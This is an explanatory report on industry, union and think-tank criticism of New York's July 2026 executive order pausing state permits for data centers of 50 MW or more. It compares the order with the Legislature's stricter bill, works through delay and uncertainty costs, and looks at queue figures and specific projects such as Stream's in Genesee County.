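# Industry and Think-Tank Criticism of New York's 2026 Data Center Moratorium

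## What the order paused and who objected

New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat then running for reelection, signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. The order paused certain environmental permits for large new data centers, the buildings that house cloud computing and artificial intelligence, and made New York the first US state with a statewide pause of this kind. Hochul said the state needed time to write rules on data centers' electricity, water and noise. Business associations, trade groups, construction unions and free-market think tanks objected within days. Environmental groups and many state legislators also objected, because they wanted Hochul to sign a stricter bill that the Legislature had passed in June.

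### What 50 megawatts means

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A hyperscale data center is a very large one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes thousands of servers, a massive demand for energy and a steady supply of cooling water. There is no agreed size at which a data center becomes "hyperscale". Davis Wright Tremaine's law-firm briefing, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, puts it at typically more than 100 megawatts (MW). State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the Legislature's bill, used the word for anything over 20 MW in the New York State Senate press release *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), while Hochul set her threshold at 50 MW.

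A megawatt measures the rate of electricity use. Fifty megawatts is 50,000 kilowatts, about what 33,000 portable space heaters draw when all are running at once. According to the law firm Cuddy & Feder, a data center that uses this much power typically has at least 150,000 square feet of floor space, more than two and a half football fields.

Assemblymember Anna Kelles, a supporter of the bill, wrote in a New York State Assembly (2026) newsletter that the 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) of data centers then waiting for a grid connection would use almost twice as much energy as all of the state's households. At that ratio, one 50 MW facility would use a little under 1% as much energy as all those households. The ratio seems to be based on data centers running at full load all year, so the real share would be somewhat lower.

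### How the pause works

The pause works through the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits. DEC can hold up only projects that meet the order's definition. *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Davis Polk, gives the fullest summary of that definition. It covers a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses computing equipment, runs around the clock and consumes or can consume 50 MW or more. A building wired for 60 MW therefore counts even if its owner plans to start at 30 MW. The definition excludes facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium.

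For projects that do meet it, DEC must hold all applications for discretionary permits "in abeyance", neither granting nor refusing them. Discretionary permits are those an agency may grant, refuse or attach conditions to, using its own judgment. Davis Wright Tremaine lists certain wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as examples. The hold applies to expansions as well as new buildings, and to applications filed after July 14. Ministerial approvals continue, because agency staff must grant them once an applicant meets fixed conditions. Davis Polk's examples include registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges. In *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, Beveridge & Diamond interprets the order as also pausing the separate environmental review that each data center application would otherwise get under state law.

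An application is exempt from the pause if DEC had determined it to be complete before July 14. A complete application contains what the agency needs to start a review, and DEC can still refuse the permit afterwards. Some early news coverage was imprecise about this test. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, described the order as applying to data centers that had not yet received permits to begin construction. The law firms agree that the order's application depends on the status of the permit application. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order has no exemption for projects already under construction. A developer who has broken ground but still needs one DEC permit may therefore have to stop and wait, while a competitor who has not started building can proceed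 with a complete application.

Local governments keep all their powers. They can still change zoning and approve or refuse site plans and building permits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a project above 50 MW that needs no discretionary DEC permit may therefore go ahead on local approvals alone. It is hard to tell how many projects could do this, but a site with rows of diesel backup generators will often need a state air permit.

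### When the pause ends

The order sets no time limit on the moratorium, although Hochul said it would last up to one year, as Good Morning America reported, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gives the same limit. DEC can start processing applications again when the Department of Public Service (DPS), the staff of the state's utility regulator, submits a final generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) with a statement of its findings. A GEIS is one study of the effects of a whole class of projects. This one must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities, and DPS must take public comments and hold a hearing.

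The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the governor expected the pause to last about a year but that the order set no deadline. Davis Polk told clients that their incomplete applications were on hold for an "indefinite period". The governor's estimate may well prove right, but a developer who has to tell a lender when construction will start cannot rely on it.

There are firm dates in the order, for other pieces of work:

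- By mid-September 2026, Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had to publish guidance for towns negotiating benefits from developers. DPS had to form a working group on connecting data centers to the grid by the same time, with a report due a month later.
- By December 31, 2026, DPS must hold a technical conference on large loads, meaning customers whose demand is big enough to require a grid study of their own.
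- By February 12, 2027, DPS must publish a white paper with a comprehensive proposal for connecting such customers.
- By July 2027, DEC must report on whether the state's rules for water withdrawals need changing.

The pause is not set to end on any of these dates. DPS could publish its white paper on time in February and still have months of work left on the GEIS.

The order also doesn't settle who pays for the grid. According to Hughes and Chayes, Hochul said that data centers would have to generate their own power or pay a premium for it. The order only requires DPS to consider a mechanism, such as a "Grid Acceleration Fund" that data centers would pay into before they connect. Hochul separately promised legislation to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers. That legislation would have to pass in the 2027 session.

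### The Legislature's stricter bill

Six weeks before the order, on June 4, both houses passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Harris Beach Murtha's *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, published by Best Law Firms, gives the vote as 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate. The Senate vote was probably 43 to 17, the count reported by TechInformed and shown in the roll call in PolicyRisk's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*.

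| | The order | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of project paused | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Approvals paused | Discretionary DEC permits | Any new DEC permit, registration or other approval |
| Projects that escape | Applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Projects under construction by the date the Act takes effect |
| End of the pause | When DPS submits the final GEIS; no date | One year after the Act takes effect |
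| Statewide study | By DPS, no deadline | By DEC, within 18 months |
| Permanent rules | None yet; agencies are to study and propose them | Separate utility rates, renewable-power quotas, public hearings, payments to host communities, wage standards |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed; neither signed nor vetoed |

On exempt uses the two are close. DLA Piper finds carve-outs for manufacturing, research, education and medical care in both.

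The Act is stricter than the order in almost every row, and some of it would apply to existing data centers. Any facility with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to meet a renewable power quota of one-third in 2030, two-thirds by 2035 and 90% in 2040, according to Best Law Firms. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) highlighted this part of the bill for the utility trade. But the Act's pause is more predictable, because it would expire after a year whether or not DEC had finished its study. The study is due after 18 months, so permits could resume before it was complete. Under the order, the pause lasts until the study is finished, so a developer whose main fear is an open-ended wait has some reason to prefer the Act on that point.

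Hochul has kept both possibilities open. Axios reported that on the day of the order, her staff called the bill "complicated" and said she would work on it with the Legislature later in the year. Assemblymember Bill Conrad, a cosponsor, told the public broadcaster BTPM (2026) that he expected Hochul to seek amendments and that bills of this sort usually wait until December. Hughes (2026) noted in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that Hochul often leaves large or controversial bills until late in the year.

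Hochul defeated the Republican Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive, in the November 3 election, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026). Blakeman had opposed a statewide moratorium and wanted local governments to negotiate their own deals with technology companies. A new governor could have rescinded the order in January, so Hochul's victory ruled out the quickest way to end it.

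The Act's fate was still undecided a month later. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported on December 2 that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it. Besides signing the bill as it stands or vetoing it, Hochul could sign it after lawmakers agree to amend it. In a batch of 61 bills that she finished on November 23, she vetoed 21 and signed 40, at least five of them only after lawmakers agreed to pass changes the next year, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. Such a deal could set the threshold anywhere from 20 to 50 MW. Foley & Lardner warned that a project designed now to fit just under 50 MW could still be covered later.

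### The critics and their interests

The first news reports on the order are reliable evidence of what the critics said on July 14, but not of whether they were right, because nobody could have checked a prediction about investment on the day of the announcement. Knowing what each group has at stake helps in judging its claims.

Trade groups have the most direct interest. The Data Center Coalition represents companies that build, own and lease data centers, and those companies bear the cost when a permit is held. But Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York City, supported the order.

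Business associations represent a wider group of employers, most of whom will never own a data center but might sell land, services or credit to someone who does. Stacey Sikes, acting president of the Long Island Association, told Hughes and Chayes that the order sends the wrong signal and that investment and innovation "will locate elsewhere". Such groups also defend the state's general reputation among investors, which a single order might damage even where no data center was planned. This concern is real but hard to measure, and The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that New York had not been a destination for the largest data centers anyway.

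Construction unions want data center work. Mark McManus, general president of the United Association, whose plumbers and pipefitters install the pipes that cool the servers, called the moratorium a job-killer and said Hochul should have put guardrails in place instead. The unions' position is more mixed than his statement suggests, because both the order and the Act promote union-friendly terms such as prevailing wages and apprenticeships. Those terms might or might not make up for having fewer projects.

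Property and environmental lawyers also wrote about the order, but many of their memos explain it more than criticize it. The memos are written for developers, lenders and landowners, whom the firms hope to have as clients. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the governor had the authority to suspend permit processing, whether the order amounts to new regulation made without the formal procedure, and whether developers who have already spent heavily have acquired rights that the state must respect. The memos are good evidence of what the order does, because a firm that misstated its terms would embarrass itself in front of clients. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it will do, because firms are more likely to get work from clients who are worried.

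The think tanks have no permits at risk. The R Street Institute in Washington and the Goldwater Institute in Arizona argue for free markets and limited government, and the Manhattan Institute in New York City takes conservative positions on the state's economic and energy policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also in Washington, favors policies that speed up the adoption of technology and gets some of its funding from technology companies. All four would likely oppose a moratorium on principle, so their arguments and data are more useful than the fact that they object.

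Politicians also objected. Blakeman, who was in the middle of a campaign, blamed Hochul for the state's high utility costs and weak economic development. Ed Ra, the Republican minority leader in the Assembly, accepted the case for a deliberate approach but said New York's environmental reviews already cause delays and add costs. President Donald Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, saying it would hold back jobs and help China.

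The order's defenders have interests too. Hochul was seeking votes from people angry about their electricity bills, and Gonzalez and Kelles were promoting their own legislation. Environmental groups such as Food & Water Watch had campaigned for a moratorium, and complained that Hochul's version left out smaller data centers that also face local opposition. Claims from interested parties should be checked rather than dismissed, because often the only people who know whether a company is about to take its project to another state are the ones who would lose money if it did.

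The critics' case comes down to five objections:

1. Developers who cannot get a permit in New York will build in another state, and the investment will not come back when the pause ends.
2. New York will lose the construction work, permanent jobs, tax revenue and land sales that the projects would have brought.
3. Slower construction of data centers will weaken the United States in its competition with China over AI.
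4. New York's own energy policy, and not the data centers, is the real cause of its high prices and strained grid.
5. The state could have written rules on grid costs, water and noise while it went on processing applications.

The first and third of these are in tension, because if a developer moves a project from New York to another state, New York loses the investment but the United States still gets the data center.

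## How a one-year delay could become a permanent loss

Critics think a temporary pause could do lasting damage because a data center built in Pennsylvania will not move to New York when New York starts issuing permits again. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, a July 2026 feature in the real-estate publication Commercial Observer, gives the fullest version of this argument. Data center deals take years to put together, and lenders and tenants want certainty before they commit. Developers already wait a long time for power, so another delay would be hard to absorb, and they can avoid it by building in other states.

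### Who makes the argument

Nina Roket, co-managing partner of the law firm Olshan, told Commercial Observer that "if anything is going to halt a deal, it's uncertainty." In her view, an operator that doesn't know how the state will let it run a data center loses interest in the site, the financing falls through, and the deal goes to another state. Roket accepts that data centers need regulation, but thinks New York should write the rules while projects go ahead.

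Brent Gilfedder, a partner at King & Spalding, said a developer who wants to start construction in the next two or three years has little reason to pursue a New York site without knowing what the state will decide. He also pointed to the long wait for a grid connection. But he expected some developers to stay and shrink their projects to just under 50 MW.

Carlo Scissura is president of the New York Building Congress, which represents the city's construction industry. He was more hopeful than the lawyers and wanted a short moratorium followed by a clear way forward, but he feared that states already building would get the projects, jobs and tax base. Jay Neveloff, who chairs the US real-estate practice at HSF Kramer, predicted more bluntly in Commercial Observer's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that any state standing in the way of progress "will be left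 behind."

None of the four named a project that had left, and in July it was too early to expect one. But their account of how uncertainty affects investment has support from the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, which has no stake in data center deals. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), issued five months before the moratorium, warned that uncertainty about connection dates and upgrade costs "can undermine investment decisions." The commission was writing about the grid, not environmental permits, but a lender is unlikely to care which agency causes the uncertainty.

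The critics are also right that developers have other places to go. *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, a briefing from the law firm Thompson Hine, points out that they still have "ample regional alternatives." Those alternatives may become less attractive, since even Texas Governor Greg Abbott called in June for sweeping regulation of data centers.

### Where the pause falls in a project's life

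A proposed New York site often competes with sites elsewhere from the start. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that developers frequently apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the most favorable site, which they choose mainly by whether power is available and how soon the data center can serve its customers.

The developer then asks for power. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's transmission grid, describes the procedure for large loads in *Comments of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc* (2025), a filing to federal regulators. NYISO first does a system impact study to check whether the new load would make the grid less reliable, using a model of the grid as it is expected to look in five years. The study's results are not binding. The utility that owns the local transmission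 lines then does a facility study to determine which upgrades the project needs, and the developer and the utility set the cost and timing in an agreement.

While these studies run, the developer can apply for DEC environmental permits and local approvals. The developer also looks for a tenant, usually a large technology company, and for lenders, who will want a signed lease. The lease needs a delivery date, and the developer can't promise one without knowing when the permits will come. Lenders' doubts probably matter more than they did a few years ago. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the biggest cloud services, will spend more cash than they bring in during 2026 and 2027, and finds that debt, leases and guarantees are financing more of the construction.

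The table's timings for the grid stages come from *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, a guide that National Grid, the upstate utility, issued in March 2026. Goldman Sachs estimated the time for the building.

| Stage | Who controls it | Usual time | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talks about power | Developer and utility | 1 to 3 months | None |
| System impact study | NYISO | 6 to 12 months | None |
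| Facility study | Utility | 9 to 15 months | None |
| State environmental permits | DEC | Varies | On hold, unless the application was complete before July 14 |
| Local approvals | Town, city or county | Varies | None |
| Lease and financing | Tenant and lenders | Varies | Indirect: no firm delivery date |
| Grid upgrades and connection | Utility and contractors | 2 years or more | Indirect, if the developer will not pay until permits are certain |
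| Building the data center | Developer | 18 to 24 months after permits | Cannot go ahead without a permit that is on hold |

The order directly stops only one of these stages, but a developer's willingness to pay for the others depends on that one. The early stages are cheap. National Grid charges up to $30,000 for early advice, NYISO takes a $150,000 deposit for its study, and the facility study costs $200,000 to $500,000. The developer must then pay roughly 10% of the connection's cost before detailed engineering begins. The state-owned New York Power Authority (NYPA) requires security for the full cost, and its 2024 guide appears to put the construction phase at $35 million to $80 million. Few developers will want to put up that much before they know whether DEC will grant a permit, and on what terms.

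The pause therefore most delays projects that would be hard to abandon. A developer who has bought land, finished the grid studies and lacks only a DEC permit loses a full year, but would give up a large investment by leaving. One who has just requested a grid study might lose no time and could drop the site for a few hundred thousand dollars. The critics' argument fits this second developer best, because modest doubt would be enough to make them choose another state.

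### What the year costs and what the uncertainty costs

A calculation with assumed numbers can separate the cost of waiting from the cost of not knowing the rules. Suppose a New York project would be worth $100 million to its developer today, after all costs, if DEC were issuing permits as normal. The developer discounts future money at 10% a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1.00 now. If the whole project happens one year later, it is worth $100 million divided by 1.10, or about $90.9 million, a loss of about 9%.

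If the developer also sees a 20% chance that New York's new rules will make the project unworkable and therefore worthless, the project's expected value falls to 80% of $90.9 million, or about $72.7 million. The total loss is about 27%, with two-thirds of it due to the uncertainty and one-third to the delay.

The next table gives the loss in value for other combinations, still at a 10% discount rate.

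| Chance that the new rules make the project unworkable | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 24% | 27% | 34% |

Suppose also that the developer has a second site, in another state, where the same project would be worth $85 million. If New York's only drawback is a one-year delay, the project is worth $90.9 million there and the developer stays. If there is also a 20% chance of unworkable rules, the New York project is worth $72.7 million and the developer leaves. Once the data center is running at the second site, New York has lost it for good, even if the rules turn out to be mild.

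So Roket is right to put uncertainty ahead of delay, at least for developers who think bad rules are a serious risk. A developer who put that risk at 5% would expect to lose more from the one-year delay than from the rules. Gilfedder's example is also about uncertainty. A project due to start construction in 2028 or 2029 would still have a year or more to get its permits if the pause ended in mid-2027, so the pause alone might not delay it.

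The example probably exaggerates the effect of the order in one respect, because some of the risk existed before July 14. The Public Service Commission had been considering new charges for data centers since February, and both houses of the Legislature had passed the Act in June. A developer who already saw a 15% chance of unworkable rules would have valued the project at $85 million before the order. The drop to $72.7 million would then be a loss of about 14%, roughly half the figure in the simple version.

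In another respect, the example understates the potential loss. It assumes that the developer earns the same money a year later, but a tenant who needs computing capacity by a certain date may sign with someone else, costing the developer the whole lease. In June, Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* quoted Graham Coates, a partner at Holland & Knight, as saying that the most critical issue for these projects was building them "as quickly as possible."

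The size of the risk depends on what the state might demand. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* describes a policy outline in which Empire State Development suggested that developers contribute $1 million per megawatt to host communities, or $50 million for the smallest project the order covers. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* notes that Hochul's planned repeal of the sales tax exemption would raise the price of electrical equipment and processors. Both measures would cost developers a lot, but neither is a ban. A developer can budget for a known payment and see whether the project still makes money, so publishing the rules would reduce uncertainty even if complying were expensive. In October, the local news report *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026) described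 officials as still developing the rules.

### When the pause adds no delay

The calculation above assumes that a 12-month pause delays a project by 12 months. This isn't true if the developer would have spent those months waiting for a grid study anyway.

Suppose the developer needs both a finished grid study and a DEC permit before starting construction, the permit takes 12 months, and the developer starts both processes on the day the pause begins. The permit would be ready in month 12 without the pause and in month 24 with a 12-month pause. Construction starts when the slower of the two processes is finished.

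| Length of grid studies | Construction starts without the pause | Construction starts with the pause | Delay from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 18 months | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| 36 months | Month 36 | Month 36 | None |

National Grid estimates that the system impact study and the facility study together take 15 to 27 months. A developer who started both studies when the pause began would lose between zero and nine months. The order has no end date, so the pause might last longer than 12 months, and each extra month would delay any project whose grid studies had already finished.

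Thompson Hine warned that delayed projects could add to congestion in the interconnection queues once permitting resumes. If grid studies continue during the moratorium, however, a backlog seems more likely at DEC, which may have a year's worth of applications to process at once.

The order does not stop the grid studies, and NYISO does its part of them under a federally approved tariff. But the order directs DPS to have the transmission owners review how they study large loads, so the procedure may change while projects are going through it.

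Some of the pressure to change NYISO's large load interconnection process comes from federal regulators and predates the order. In February 2026, *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* (McManus, 2026) described possible revisions that NYISO itself had put forward. Slides from NYISO (2026) record a concern at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that the current study isn't mandatory and isn't sophisticated enough to measure the effects of large loads. A developer might therefore have to repeat or extend a study even if the moratorium were lifted.

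### How long large loads wait in New York

Large loads in New York wait a long time for power, but it is hard to say exactly how long because so few have completed the process. National Grid's stages add up to at least 40 months from the first conversation until the power comes on. NYPA's 2024 guide gives a total of about 42 to 80 months, which is less than the sum of its six phases, apparently because some of them overlap.

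Developers have been more optimistic. NYSRC (2026), the council that sets reliability rules for the state's grid, listed all 51 large loads in NYISO's queue on April 30, 2026, with the date of each request and the date the developer hoped to have power. The median gap between the two dates is about 31 months. The list includes chip factories and a wastewater plant as well as data centers.

Many of those hopes were unrealistic before the moratorium. Thirty-five of the 51 projects were due to be in service by the end of 2027, and five of those dates had already passed when the council made its list. Bisnow reported in June that only one of the 51 was under construction. A data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, so most of the projects not yet under construction in mid-2026 would not have opened before 2028 even without the moratorium.

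The list also suggests that many projects were still in the study stage when Hochul signed the order. Thirty of the 51 had joined the queue since January 2025, so by July 14 they had been waiting less than 18 months. For many of them, the pause probably overlaps with a wait they already faced.

It is unclear how many of the queued projects would have gone ahead. NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), by the independent monitor of the state's electricity markets, found that about 500 MW of large loads had entered service in New York in the past decade, most of it for cryptocurrency mining. The queue held more than 12,000 MW. The past decade is a poor guide to the AI boom, but the gap is a reason not to count every queued megawatt as a potential loss from the moratorium. In February, the Public Service Commission also noted that requests may be speculative or duplicates of one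 another. A developer that files in three states for a single data center will build in at most one of them.

The pause could delay some projects by a full year because they don't have to wait for a long grid study. The market monitor cautioned that developers can build some large loads quickly. NYISO's study covers only loads above 10 MW that connect at 115 kilovolts or more, and loads of at least 80 MW that connect at lower voltages. A 60 MW data center on a lower-voltage line is therefore large enough for the moratorium but doesn't need the study. Commercial Observer also mentions developers who leave the queue and generate their own power. In New York, a developer who did this with gas turbines would almost certainly need one of the paused air permits.

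### The queue figures that describe power plants

Commercial Observer's evidence for slow connections comes from RMI, a nonprofit that works on the energy transition. The feature reports that more than 2,200 GW of projects are waiting in US interconnection queues, that the average time from request to operation rose from under two years in 2008 to almost five years in 2024, and that only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024. It gives these figures right after explaining how data centers queue for power.

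The figures are accurate, but they cover power plants and batteries that would supply electricity to the grid, not data centers that would draw from it. RMI's *The Interconnection Queue Continues to Be a Barrier to US Economic Competitiveness* explains that the two kinds of connection follow separate processes. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) has matching data, dividing the total into about 1,400 GW of generation and 890 GW of storage. These figures don't show how long a data center waits or how likely it is to be built.

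Queue times for power plants affect data centers indirectly, because new data centers need new power plants. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* found that generation projects that reached construction in 2025 had spent an average of more than seven years in New York's queue, compared with 2.9 years in the queue for the main Texas grid. A developer who prefers Texas because it can add power plants faster would already have preferred it before July 14.

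Moving also takes time, because a developer who leaves New York after a year of studies has to get a grid connection at the new site. If that means starting the process again, staying may well be quicker even with the pause. The threat to leave is most believable from a developer who already has a second application under way in another state. Goldman Sachs' finding that developers often apply in several regions suggests this is common and is probably the critics' best evidence on this point.

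### Whether the spending will still be there

Finally, critics argue that the moratorium comes at the worst possible time. Commercial Observer quotes Accuris, an engineering and supply-chain data company, which expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. It also reports that Goldman Sachs projected in mid-2025 that capital spending would total $1.15 trillion from 2025 through 2027, compared with $477 billion from 2022 through 2024. About a year later, the bank thought that spending could reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone.

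The Accuris figure was out of date when the feature ran. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex $600 bn in 2026* (2025) had given the same total and percentage the previous December. By August 2026, the analyst consensus for the year had risen to $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). S&P Global Ratings projects more than $1.3 trillion by 2027. The boom is larger than Commercial Observer described, which makes a one-year pause look more costly.

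However, the same forecasts weaken the idea that a state can miss its only chance. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows annual spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) reports a forecast that four companies alone will spend more than $5 trillion by the end of the decade. If these forecasts are roughly right, a state that reopens in the second half of 2027 will have more investment to compete for than when it closed. New York could lose particular projects permanently and still get a share of later ones.

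Forecasts this far ahead deserve some suspicion, given how much Goldman Sachs changed its own in a single year. They also don't show how much of the money New York would have received. Hyperscalers spend around the world, and Goldman Sachs estimated AI investment in the United States at $581 billion in 2026. New York's share was already small. Commercial Observer cites the research company Cleanview, which counted 25 planned data centers in the state, against 241 in Texas.

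Power shortages elsewhere might help New York recover. Goldman Sachs expects that the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest power markets may have to turn away some future data centers because they are not adding enough generation. A New York site with a finished grid study would be valuable to a developer turned away there. But New York's supply is getting tighter too, as NYISO told federal regulators, so this advantage would belong more to particular sites than to the state as a whole.

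Commercial Observer also includes a contrary argument from Jared Dubrowsky, who works on environmental insurance at Howden U.S. He suggested that more efficient computing will reduce the need for massive data centers, and that some will be "antiquated before they're finished." He compared them to early IBM computers, which filled buildings and had less memory than a floppy disk. On this view, a long delay makes a project more likely to be obsolete before it opens.

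The comparison is weak because as computers shrank, people bought far more of them and used them for far more things, so total demand for computing rose. Forecasts for the next few years also show demand rising. Goldman Sachs expects US data centers to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Dubrowsky may still be right about the 2030s, which these forecasts don't cover. Buildings and transmission lines built now should still be in use then.

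Obsolescence would also affect paused projects unevenly. A developer who hasn't started building can update the design during the pause and order newer processors later. A developer who has already broken ground and is waiting for one last DEC permit has less freedom to change the building, and would suffer most if the technology changed. For the state, a fall in demand would make the pause look prudent, because New York would have avoided grid upgrades for customers who never arrived. The order directs DPS to consider how to protect ratepayers from the cost of such upgrades.

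## What has happened to New York's projects since July

By early December 2026, almost five months after the moratorium took effect, the state's two largest disputed projects were both still pending: Stream Data Centers' plan in Genesee County and TeraWulf's plan in Lansing. The moratorium had put their state permits in doubt, but both projects also faced other obstacles. In Lansing, the town board had become a more immediate obstacle than the moratorium.

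### How much was at stake

Published figures for what the moratorium put at risk differ widely because they count different things. The best-known figure comes from NYISO's interconnection queue. According to DLA Piper, the order cites nearly 12 GW of requests in the queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025. Bisnow gives the May total as 12,670 MW. The queue has grown about twelvefold in four years. It held six large loads totaling 1,045 MW in 2022 and 29 totaling 6,055 MW in July 2025. By January 2026 it held 48 totaling more than 11 GW, according to the local news report *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026).

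Cleanview counts only large data centers whose power capacity it can identify. Commercial Observer published Cleanview's figures for New York and the two leading states. The averages in this table are megawatts divided by the number of sites.

| State | Operating sites | Operating capacity | Average | Planned sites | Planned capacity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 9 | 205 MW | 23 MW | 25 | 9,797 MW | 392 MW |
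| Virginia | 371 | 17,378 MW | 47 MW | 438 | 36,406 MW | 83 MW |
| Texas | 129 | 7,036 MW | 55 MW | 241 | 98,633 MW | 409 MW |

New York's existing data centers are small, averaging less than half the order's 50 MW threshold. The planned ones would have 48 times the total capacity of the existing ones, compared with 14 times in Texas and twice in Virginia. New York therefore had little hyperscale industry to lose in July, but many proposals. Even if developers built every proposed data center, the state would have far less capacity than Virginia has today.

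The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* reports that around 20 hyperscale projects are on hold, close to Cleanview's 25. Fewer could have applications at DEC, because developers still waiting for grid studies may not have applied for permits yet.

The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Bisnow reported $10 billion of data center projects due by 2030. *New York Lawmakers Pass One-Year Permitting Ban for New Data Centers* (Levin, 2026) gives $28 billion for active and planned projects, almost none of which are under construction yet. But Axios puts the Genesee County project alone at $19.4 billion, almost twice Bisnow's total for the state. At that project's cost of about $39 million per megawatt, $10 billion would pay for only about 260 MW. Some of the figures probably include the computers and others only the buildings, and none of them is a good estimate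 of what New York would lose.

### Why the queue overstates what will be built

The 12 GW figure seems to include other industries, though it is often described as demand from data centers. The New York Public Service Commission (2026) gave almost the same figure, 11.9 GW, for all large loads in the queue in February. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) lists chip factories, hydrogen production and other advanced manufacturing among these loads. The order doesn't pause permits for chip factories, so their demand should not count as a possible loss.

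A place in the queue also means only that a developer has asked for a study. NYISO doesn't approve projects, choose their sites or build them. Some developers ask for power in several states, and some request the most they might ever use. Bisnow describes the Cayuga Lake project as a 138 MW campus that could grow to 400 MW.

Of the 6,055 MW waiting in the queue in July 2025, NYISO's own forecasters expected only roughly 2,500 to 4,000 MW, or 41% to 66%, to be on the system by 2035. The same shares of the May 2026 queue would be 5,200 to 8,400 MW. This estimate is rough because later requests may be more or less likely to be built than earlier ones. NYISO MMU (2026), from the market monitor, lists NYISO's lack of information about future large loads among the problems with the connection process.

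Bisnow compares the 51 waiting projects with 106 projects, totaling about 14 GW, that it says NYISO has connected since 2019. The comparison makes the waiting projects look more likely to be built than they are. The 106 connected projects can't be mostly large loads, since the market monitor found that only about 500 MW of large loads entered service in a decade, so they don't show how many queued data centers will be built.

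### What has slowed four projects

The four projects below differ in size and in how the order affects them. The accounts of Stream and TeraWulf cover events up to December, but those of Vulcan and DataBank are from July.

| Project | Size | Main obstacles | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, Genesee County | 500 MW | State permits and environmental review | Yes, if it still needs a discretionary DEC permit |
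| TeraWulf, Lansing | Up to about 300 MW | Town board, lawsuits, state permits | Probably |
| Vulcan, Seneca Lake | 107 MW now; 200 MW more requested | Power, money, unclear state rules | DEC would not say |
| DataBank, Orangetown | Under 50 MW | Local planning board | No |

### Stream in Genesee County

Stream wants to build a 2.2-million-square-foot data center at the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) in the town of Alabama, close to the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. On December 4, Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* described a growing dispute over Indigenous land rights, the environment and the state's electricity supply.

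The moratorium may still apply to STAMP, although the headline suggests otherwise. When Axios asked about the project in July, a member of Hochul's staff said the order would affect any project that still needed discretionary permits from DEC. The order does not exempt STAMP by name, so whether it applies depends on which permits Stream still needs and whether its applications were complete before July 14.

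Stream is buying the site from Plug Power, a New York hydrogen company. WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026) reported that the $142 million deal was going ahead but that its final deadline had moved to March 31, 2027. Plug's announcement, republished by Hydrogen Central, shows that the land sale could close sooner. The March deadline applies to the other assets and allows more time for New York's environmental and regulatory reviews.

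Plug announced the new terms on July 13, the day before Hochul signed the order, so the signing cannot have caused the extension. The companies may have expected a pause, since the Legislature had passed the Act in June. Plug's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, spoke against the moratorium in a video on the day of the announcement, saying New York could protect the grid and taxpayers without slowing projects already underway.

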